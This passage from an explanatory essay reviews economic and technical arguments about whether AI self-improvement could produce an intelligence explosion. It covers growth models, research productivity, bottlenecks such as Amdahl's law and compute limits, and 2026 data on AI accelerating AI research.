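Kauffman also helped apply the idea to history in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018). He and his coauthors argue that people have tinkered in much the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and that this was bound to produce something like the Industrial Revolution eventually. They think it happened in England largely by accident, and that rulers who seized inventors' property could delay the takeoff but not prevent it.

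Their simulation matches world output since the year 1 fairly well, but this is only modest support for their model. They used the actual history of population as an input, and population has its own sharp upturn, so part of the match comes from the input data. A related paper, *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), acknowledges that population growth is a simple alternative explanation for the shape of the output curve.

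The model also omits the work of trying out combinations. A hundred things have about 10^30 combinations, yet in the equation people can turn the same share of them into real products as when there were only three things. Cortês and colleagues suggest limiting growth by the number of inventors, but leave that version for future work. AI could supply many more inventors, but they would still have to wait for physical tests.

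Koppl and colleagues cite von Foerster's failed forecast as a warning and say they have taken on the easier task of explaining the past.

### Long-run growth as evidence for another explosion

Other researchers do draw conclusions about the future from the past. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) report that a very simple explosive model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output between the years 1 and 1973. That period ends around when population growth began to slow.

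David Roodman modeled world output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. In his best fit, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. He does not believe this will literally happen, but he shows that explosive growth follows from ordinary economics if societies reinvest in technology as they do in everything else. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, and also its technology. It has twice the inputs and uses them twice as well, so output rises fourfold. That pays for four times as much new investment, and in the next round output rises ninefold. Standard models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

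Roodman also reports where his model fits badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes all this as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

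Sceptics can reply that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the demographic transition explains this steadiness. Higher output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop between output and population stopped accelerating growth. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money directly into researchers. A richer society does not have more children, but it could buy more computers to run more AI systems.

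This is the strongest argument that long-run history offers for an explosion, because it identifies which part of the feedback loop failed and explains how AI might restore it. But it holds only if AI replaces human researchers almost completely and nothing else in the loop becomes scarce. The historical fit cannot establish either condition, just as it did not show in 1960 that birth rates were about to fall.

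The failure of von Foerster's forecast also does not show that a limit on AI must be close. World population rose about twentyfold, from roughly 300 million to 6 billion, before it fell behind his curve. A twentyfold rise in capability, starting from AI that already matched human researchers, could transform the world even if growth then levelled off.

On a curve like his, most of the growth also comes at the very end. If the singularity is 60 years away, a 32-fold rise takes about 58 years, and the total rise reaches a thousandfold less than two years later. A forecast could therefore get the date almost right and still be wrong by a factor of thirty about how far growth goes.

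## Why progress in complex technologies may get harder

In Kauffman's model of invention, everything people make becomes raw material for making more, so growing complexity speeds up invention. Other researchers argue that it makes progress harder, because each improvement takes more work than the last as a technology gains parts and those parts come to depend on one another. If they are right, a self-improving AI could keep speeding up only if its research ability grew faster than the difficulty of its research problems.

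### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave this idea its best-known name, the complexity brake, in their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity by 2045. Their main example was the human brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them observing that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so that understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

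The neuroscience example has not held up well. AI Impacts' outline of Allen's argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, immediately objected that engineers can simulate systems they do not understand. AI developers have since made much progress by building from scratch, so slow progress in neuroscience did not hold them back.

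The general claim does not depend on brains and is older than the article. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies why civilisations collapse, argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists and rules, all of which use resources. In a text on the Schumacher Center for a New Economics website, he proposes that beyond a certain point each further investment in complexity brings less benefit. A village's first irrigation canal might double the harvest, while the tenth might add very little, and by then the village might also need inspectors to settle disputes over the canals. Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, counts such diminishing returns among the main causes of collapse, and thinks modern societies will need more energy to solve their problems.

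### Patents, chips and the cost of new ideas

Tainter later looked for the same pattern in research. With Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, he used American patent records to test whether innovation was becoming less productive. In *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010), they concluded that the usual optimism about future innovation may be unwarranted. Gilbert's *The End of Invention?* describes Tainter's work on a database of three million patents. In the mid-1970s, one person or a small group commonly filed a patent, but research teams have since become much larger and the number of patents per inventor has dropped steeply. Tainter expects research to become unproductive or unaffordable "barring unforeseen developments", though an AI that could do research would be such a development.

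Patents per dollar of research and development (R&D), by contrast, rose between 1977 and 2017. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by matching patents to every American firm with employees. Patents per dollar fell only among publicly traded companies, which earlier studies had relied on. Frequently cited and breakthrough patents also became more common per dollar, which suggests that firms were not simply patenting smaller ideas. Growth from other sources weakened, which suggests that slow economic growth is poor evidence of a shortage of ideas.

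Patent counts don't measure how much harder it has become to improve a particular technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; published in a journal in 2020), is the best-known study of that question. The four economists treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and estimate the number of researchers by dividing R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a regularity known as Moore's law, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed a little, so productivity per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

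The figure of 18 depends on whose research is counted. The economists' alternatives range from 8 to 352, and the highest come from Intel, whose spending grew unusually fast. Nintil, a research blog, left out chip designers and looked only at the manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers, and still found that effort rose about eightfold in just twenty years. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that four further assumptions, including that the most talented engineers left for software companies, could turn the 18-fold rise into a halving. But they do not believe that effort stayed constant, and the rise itself seems secure.

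Their deeper objection is to Bloom and colleagues' assumption that each idea improves chips by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold rather than falling 18-fold, because a doubling now adds far more transistors. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit and that they care about exponential growth, which is getting harder to sustain. Their choice is sensible for a debate about takeoff, since percentage growth distinguishes a feedback loop that speeds up from one that dies out.

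On that test, the chip figures are surprisingly favourable to an explosion. Bloom and colleagues summarise each case with β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in Jones's model. For chips it is only 0.2. Density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If denser chips had translated into proportionally more research, the returns exponent would have been 1.8, well within the range that produces runaway growth. Even with the 352-fold figure, density doubled about two and a half times for each doubling of effort.

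β is much higher in other fields, at 4.5 to 7.2 for corn yields and 3.4 for the economy as a whole. Both are far above the level at which a loop dies out. The economy-wide number is shaky because it is based on total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that by this measure American technology went backwards between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Corn and chips are better evidence, and they have opposite implications for takeoff even though ideas get harder to find in both.

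### A model of linked parts

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) propose that some technologies improve much more easily than others because of how their parts depend on one another. The four researchers, who all worked at the Santa Fe Institute, published the final version of their model in 2011. It simplifies an earlier model that Kauffman helped develop.

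In the model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components in total, including itself. A smaller car engine, for example, may need a different gearbox and cooling system. In each attempt at innovation, engineers change a component chosen at random, which gives new random costs to it and to every component that depends on it. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the engineers keep the change. Otherwise they discard it and try again.

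Progress slows because attempts to lower costs succeed less often. Suppose a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component's cost is down to 0.1. If the components are independent, one attempt in ten succeeds. If each change affects three components, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, which happens in about one attempt in 220. If each change affects ten components, about one attempt in 3.6 million succeeds.

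In the long run, cost falls with the number of attempts t as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ is the difficulty of improving a single component, and equals 1 in the example above. Halving the cost requires 2^(γd) times as many attempts. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, so a machine with a thousand loosely connected parts can improve faster than one with twenty tightly connected parts.

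The table gives the results for γ = 1. Its last column is for a technology that improves itself. Suppose the technology is an AI researcher and the cost is what we spend to run it. On a fixed budget, halving the cost doubles the number of AI researchers, so together they make twice as many attempts per day.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Attempts for the next halving of cost, compared with the last | Fall in cost from 1,000 times as many attempts | Time for the next halving if AI makes the attempts |
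|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000-fold | the same |
| 3 | 8 times | 10-fold | 4 times as long |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 2-fold | 512 times as long |

With d = 3, the next halving takes eight times as many attempts, but the loop has only doubled the rate at which AI makes them. The loop speeds up only if γd is below 1. In this mathematical form of the complexity brake, even fairly modest connections between parts are enough to stop an explosion.

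In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can therefore improve when designers start by changing it or by changing another component that affects it. The component whose easiest route to improvement involves changing the most components eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such component, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

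The model assumes that engineers search blindly, with each attempt ignoring everything they have learned, including how good the current design is. How far the model applies to AI depends on this assumption. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, and that making changes relative to the current design could change the result. The result would be completely different if half of all attempts succeeded, however good the design already was, and each success cut the cost by 1%. The cost would then fall exponentially with the number of attempts, and an AI that made the attempts itself would complete each halving in half the time of the last.

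Industrial data suggest that progress slows even when engineers use their intelligence to choose which changes to try, instead of choosing at random. Costs commonly fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to γd = 3 if production is a fair stand-in for attempts. Chips are an exception, since a β of 0.2 would mean a γd of 0.2. This may be partly because the study of Moore's law counts researchers rather than attempts, and a chip designer with modern software can test far more designs than one could in 1971.

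### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad turns this kind of evidence into a general argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes that machine intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims are so unlikely from the outset that they need very strong evidence.

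He then gives reasons to expect slower growth. Research is like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. AIs doing research would face the same problem, since the remaining discoveries are harder no matter who looks for them. Even a slight decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. Physical limits can also slow growth, as chip-makers found when transistors shrank to about ten atoms wide, and so can a single slow step in the process.

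Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips in 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those in 1972, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

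Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports his version with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability as a designer led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It is also not obvious that Turing's advantage as a designer was small. This reply is convincing because one early success cannot show that returns will persist over many later rounds.

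His reply to Bostrom is less successful. Bostrom assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant and inferred from Moore's law that recalcitrance falls as a system improves. Thorstad points to the 18-fold rise in effort and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing. But he defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not for one more doubling. If improvement is measured in transistors, the effort per unit has fallen enormously, as the 64,000-fold figure shows. Correcting Bostrom's mistake about effort only means that recalcitrance falls a little more slowly, and the equation still leads to a singularity.

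Thorstad's point that transistors are not intelligence is more convincing, but even this argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. A 400-point lead means expected odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead about 100 to 1, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody knows whether the ability to do AI research behaves more like the rating or the odds, so the survey cannot show that exponential growth in computing power brings only modest gains in research.

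A defender of fast takeoff can also object that superintelligence may not require a thousandfold increase in anything, let alone endless growth. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not be a great threat to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His argument works well against the steepest growth curves in the literature, but it is weaker against the possibility of a short burst of progress that starts with AI already close to the best human researchers.

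### More researchers or better designs

The most important reply to all these critics accepts that ideas get harder to find but holds that more research effort can compensate. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers, and the same is true of much other technology. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes this point. Human research effort cannot keep growing faster than the population forever, but AI research effort could. Thorstad notes that his claim about diminishing returns concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply.

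The gain from extra effort depends on the field. A thousandfold increase in effort is about ten doublings. At the rate of return of the American economy as a whole, that would double technology three times, a roughly eightfold gain. The chip industry's rate would imply about fifty doublings, but physical limits would stop progress before then. In the model of linked parts, a thousand times as many attempts cuts a technology's cost to a tenth if d = 3, but only to half if d = 10. Even the smaller gains would matter a great deal if they arrived within a year, but they would continue only if effort kept multiplying.

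Progress in AI software has so far looked more like progress in chips than in corn. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, or roughly sixteen times in eleven years. The number of researchers certainly did not double sixteen times, but the computing power for their experiments also grew enormously. Fast-growing resources can sustain rapid progress even as it gets harder, as they did for decades in the chip industry, so rapid progress in AI does not rule out rising difficulty.

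AI might also reduce this slowdown by changing a technology's design. McNerney and colleagues keep the connections between components fixed, but they point out that engineers often improve a technology by rearranging it, and that fewer connections should speed up progress. With d = 10, making a technology ten times cheaper takes ten billion times as many attempts. If a redesign lowered d to 3, it would take a thousand times as many.

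There is little direct evidence on whether AI can simplify the design of AI systems. Software is easier to rearrange than a car, and programmers already divide it into modules so that they can change one without breaking the rest. Trained networks are harder to divide, because a change that improves one ability can damage another. Industrial cost records already reflect the simplifications human engineers found, and costs still typically fell by about 20% with each doubling of production. To avoid this slowdown through redesign, an AI would have to be much better than those engineers at simplifying, while working on systems that nobody fully understands.

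## How one slow step can limit the whole process

A bottleneck is a step that takes as long as ever while the other steps get faster, so past a certain point speeding up the others no longer helps. This is a different obstacle from problems getting harder, which makes each improvement take more work. In a self-improvement loop, the bottleneck could be an experiment on a large computer cluster, a training run, data collection, or a task that only people can do.

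### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share, so the rest of the program limits the speed of the whole.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 95 reading, programming and analysing results, and 5 waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the 95 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast as before. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project is 16.8 times as fast. Even if AI does it instantly, the 5 days of waiting remain, so the project is at most 20 times as fast. In general,

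speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

This ceiling holds however intelligent the AI is, but it can still be high. Research at 20 times today's speed would fit a year of progress into about 18 days. The ceiling also rises sharply as the share of slow work shrinks, from 20 times today's speed when that share is 5% to 100 times when it is 1%.

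*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the share of work that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, while greater capability lets them take over tasks that only humans could do before. If a fourfold improvement in AI halved the human-only share, it would double the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. The model covers only work that AI might take over from people, and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

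Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same steps in the same amounts, but researchers can adapt. For example, when computing power is short, they can think longer about which experiments to run.

### When one input can partly replace another

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. A company will use about 5% more computing power per researcher if σ is 0.5, and about 20% more if σ is 2. If σ is 0, the company will keep the proportions fixed, just as a bicycle maker buys two wheels for every frame regardless of their price.

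If a company spends equally on computing power K and research labour L, and both start at 1, the standard formula for its research output is

output = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0.5, output is 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises output from 1 to 1.82, a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

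The result changes enormously with σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that unlimited labour can multiply output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

An economist who estimated σ at 0.5 when it was really 0.83 would therefore get the ceiling wrong by a factor of sixteen.

### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, applies this mathematics to the whole economy. Jones's growth model underlies much of the work on self-improvement. He and Tonetti treat the economy as a large set of essential tasks, which they call weak links because the scarcest of them limits total output. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold had made its rubber seals brittle, however well its other parts worked.

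If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19%. With a σ of 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

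They then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. To set the pace of automation, they estimated which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, largely by asking an AI research tool, a step they call heroic. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones presented a later run in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in which the fast case reaches 13% growth by 2040.

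So growth can explode even in a model where weak links strongly limit it, though this takes decades. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of the model by the blogger Bayesian Investor, traces its slow growth almost entirely to the low value of σ, but argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blogger expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Past data cannot settle this dispute, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

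Their results also apply more to how quickly people would get richer than to how quickly AI would improve. AI research is a tiny part of the economy and happens mostly on computers, so it could become almost fully automated while nursing and house-building barely changed. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

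### Computing power for experiments

Inside an AI company, the most likely bottleneck is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

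Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, because companies had bought so much more computing power per employee that computing power and labour seemed easy to exchange. For their second estimate, they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. The largest models had grown so much that the price of each such experiment had risen faster than wages, even though chips had become cheaper. This estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

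The two estimates have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, a loop on fixed hardware can run away, provided the returns exponent is also above 1. If σ is below 1, it can run away only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job postings. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always split its computing power between research and training one to three, the ratio a news report had suggested for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption made the number of large experiments each company could run constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power on experiments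 in 2024 and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

### Davidson's replies

In his research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson describes the objection as one of the strongest against an explosion driven by software alone. But he doubts that a shortage of computing power would stop such an explosion early.

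One of his reasons is that smarter researchers get more from each experiment. They choose better ideas to test, find errors before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from the results. If better judgement raised the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to five in ten, researchers would find five times as many improvements with the same computers. This gain is also limited, because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but smarter researchers might also find larger improvements.

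Davidson also argues that companies can test ideas on small models instead of large ones. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers already predict some properties of large models from small ones, but they add that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that better algorithms improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some advances therefore seem to help mainly at large scale, so small tests could miss them.

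This reply has a further limit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed thousandfold saving makes research faster but doesn't change whether the feedback loop can run away. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small models.

Davidson's third reply is that the bottleneck may cap the speed of progress only after a very large gain. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most roughly 30-fold.

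How far progress would get under such a ceiling depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Jones's model expresses as β. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every eight months, and automation suddenly makes progress 30 times as fast. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would then take about nine months if β is 0.3 and almost six years if β is 0.7. A bottleneck that rules out a singularity could therefore still allow a fast takeoff, but only if β is low enough.

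The ceiling also depends on how scarce labour is today. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagines a world with the same computers but only one AI researcher, who thinks slowly. If he assumed that labour and computing power were in balance, he would greatly underestimate how much extra researchers could help. With σ = 0.5, a company with a hundredth of the labour in the earlier example could raise its output about a hundredfold by adding researchers, rather than twofold. Computing power has recently grown faster than staff at the leading companies, so labour may be scarcer than the calculations assume. Another commenter on the same piece suggests that the objection might still hold if extra labour stops helping at a point that has little to do with how much computing power there is.

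In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, even with computing power for experiments held constant. They estimate a probability of about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are judgements based on uncertain inputs, and Davidson thinks the more extreme outcome is unlikely.

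### Training time

A large training run can take three months or more. Even if everything else were instant, a company that waited for each model to finish training before starting the next could train only four generations a year, so ten generations would take two and a half years.

Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a trained model repeatedly instead of starting again, though nobody knows how far that can go. They can also shorten training runs with better algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold in seven years. Davidson thinks further gains could keep shortening both training runs and experiments.

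However, a company whose algorithms become three times as efficient can use that gain either to train a better model in three months or to train an equally good one in one month. Companies have generally chosen better models. To train each generation faster and also make it better than the last, they would need efficiency to rise faster than the training requirements of better models. An intelligence explosion might raise efficiency that quickly, but training times would fall only until they reached a minimum.

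### Data from the real world

AI can produce its own training data where a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself, and models now practise mathematics and programming in a similar way. AI research also has many quick ways to measure success. But Chan and colleagues warn that in fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from feedback that is slower and more expensive to get. They also expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028.

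In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, argues that even automating AI research requires data that does not exist yet, because researchers have never written down much of what they know from experience. He gives the example of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained each step, he thinks developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to train an AI on them would fail. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that this work depends on a few human experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

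Davidson replies that AI could learn how to learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars needed far more experience, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. An AI that found one in digital work might need only a little real-world data to master other skills.

The comparison with teenagers shows that such learning is possible, but not that AI could soon discover how to do it. A new driver has also spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Reed's chip-making example is weak evidence against an explosion in software, since software research doesn't require running a chip factory. A shortage of data seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility as one where "narrow" capabilities, such as improving algorithms, accelerate while the "broad" ones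 that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. If that happened, the feedback loop could keep accelerating without producing a superintelligence.

### Laboratory and field experiments

Drug development illustrates Luuk's point that intelligence cannot speed up a physical experiment. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI did everything else instantly, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. Better scientists could choose drugs that are more likely to work, and companies could run more trials side by side. Both changes would produce more new drugs per year, but neither would shorten the six years of trials.

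Narayanan and Kapoor generalise this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so improving its technical design cannot remove them. This is convincing for clinical trials and chip factories but less so for AI software, where the main physical requirement is computing power and companies already own a great deal of it. Slow physical experiments would probably do more to delay what a superintelligence could achieve in the world than to prevent one from arising.

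### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert thinks many smaller losses will add up. He gives three conditions that a self-improvement loop must meet to become an explosion:

1. The loop is closed, so that models can keep producing better models.
2. It amplifies itself, so that each new model brings larger improvements than the last.
3. It keeps running without losing efficiency.

He expects AI to become central to its own development and to bring at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He calls this lossy self-improvement.

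One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

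Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem mathematically. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

Friction prevents an explosion only if it is large enough. If each improvement would otherwise lead to another 1.2 times as large, losing a quarter at every step makes each improvement only 0.9 times as large as the last, so they shrink toward zero. If the loss is only a tenth, the ratio is 1.08 and the improvements keep growing. Lambert's examples make it plausible that losses are large today, but they are weaker evidence about future systems, which might get better at the broad judgement he finds missing.

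### How to tell whether a bottleneck binds

Spending figures alone cannot show whether computing power is holding research back. Companies might spend a growing share of their budgets on it because researchers cannot do without scarce experiments, or because cheap computing power is replacing researchers.

Controlled trials would be better evidence, and *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for running them. A company could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power. If ten times as much AI labour barely sped up a team's work while twice as much computing power sped it up a lot, computing power would be the bottleneck. Researchers could also check whether ideas that work best on small models still work best on large ones.

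Other bottlenecks would leave different signs. If training time were the limit, the time between new generations of AI would stop shrinking even as AI did more of the research. If data were the limit, AI would improve quickly at tasks that can be checked automatically and lag at others. AI companies hold much of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring similar reports.

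Even good data might come too late to give much warning. In the earlier example with equal spending, the first doubling of research labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1. An experiment could easily miss that difference. After ten doublings, output has risen 2-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second.

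## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some of it. Outside researchers also gave AI agents whole research projects to see how far they would get alone. Anthropic is apparently improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but agents working alone did badly on the outside researchers' projects.

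In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan distinguished four things that arguments about takeoff often conflate: delegating research tasks to AI, automating those tasks, faster AI progress, and an intelligence explosion. A researcher who delegates a task may still have to check the result and redo it. A company can automate many tasks without making faster progress if something else limits it. Faster progress counts as an explosion only if it keeps speeding itself up. There is now plenty of data on delegation, some on automation, a little on the pace of progress, and almost none on an explosion.

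### How much work researchers delegate

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at customer prices, which was 62% more than in September. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth a day that October. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

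In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, whichever standard economic model he used (Kwa 2026). If, for example, coding and all other work count equally towards research output, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the gain in this example falls to twofold.

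Researchers' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, their estimate was half that.

These answers deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed them. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. People also badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools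 have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own productivity.

### Whether agents can finish the tasks

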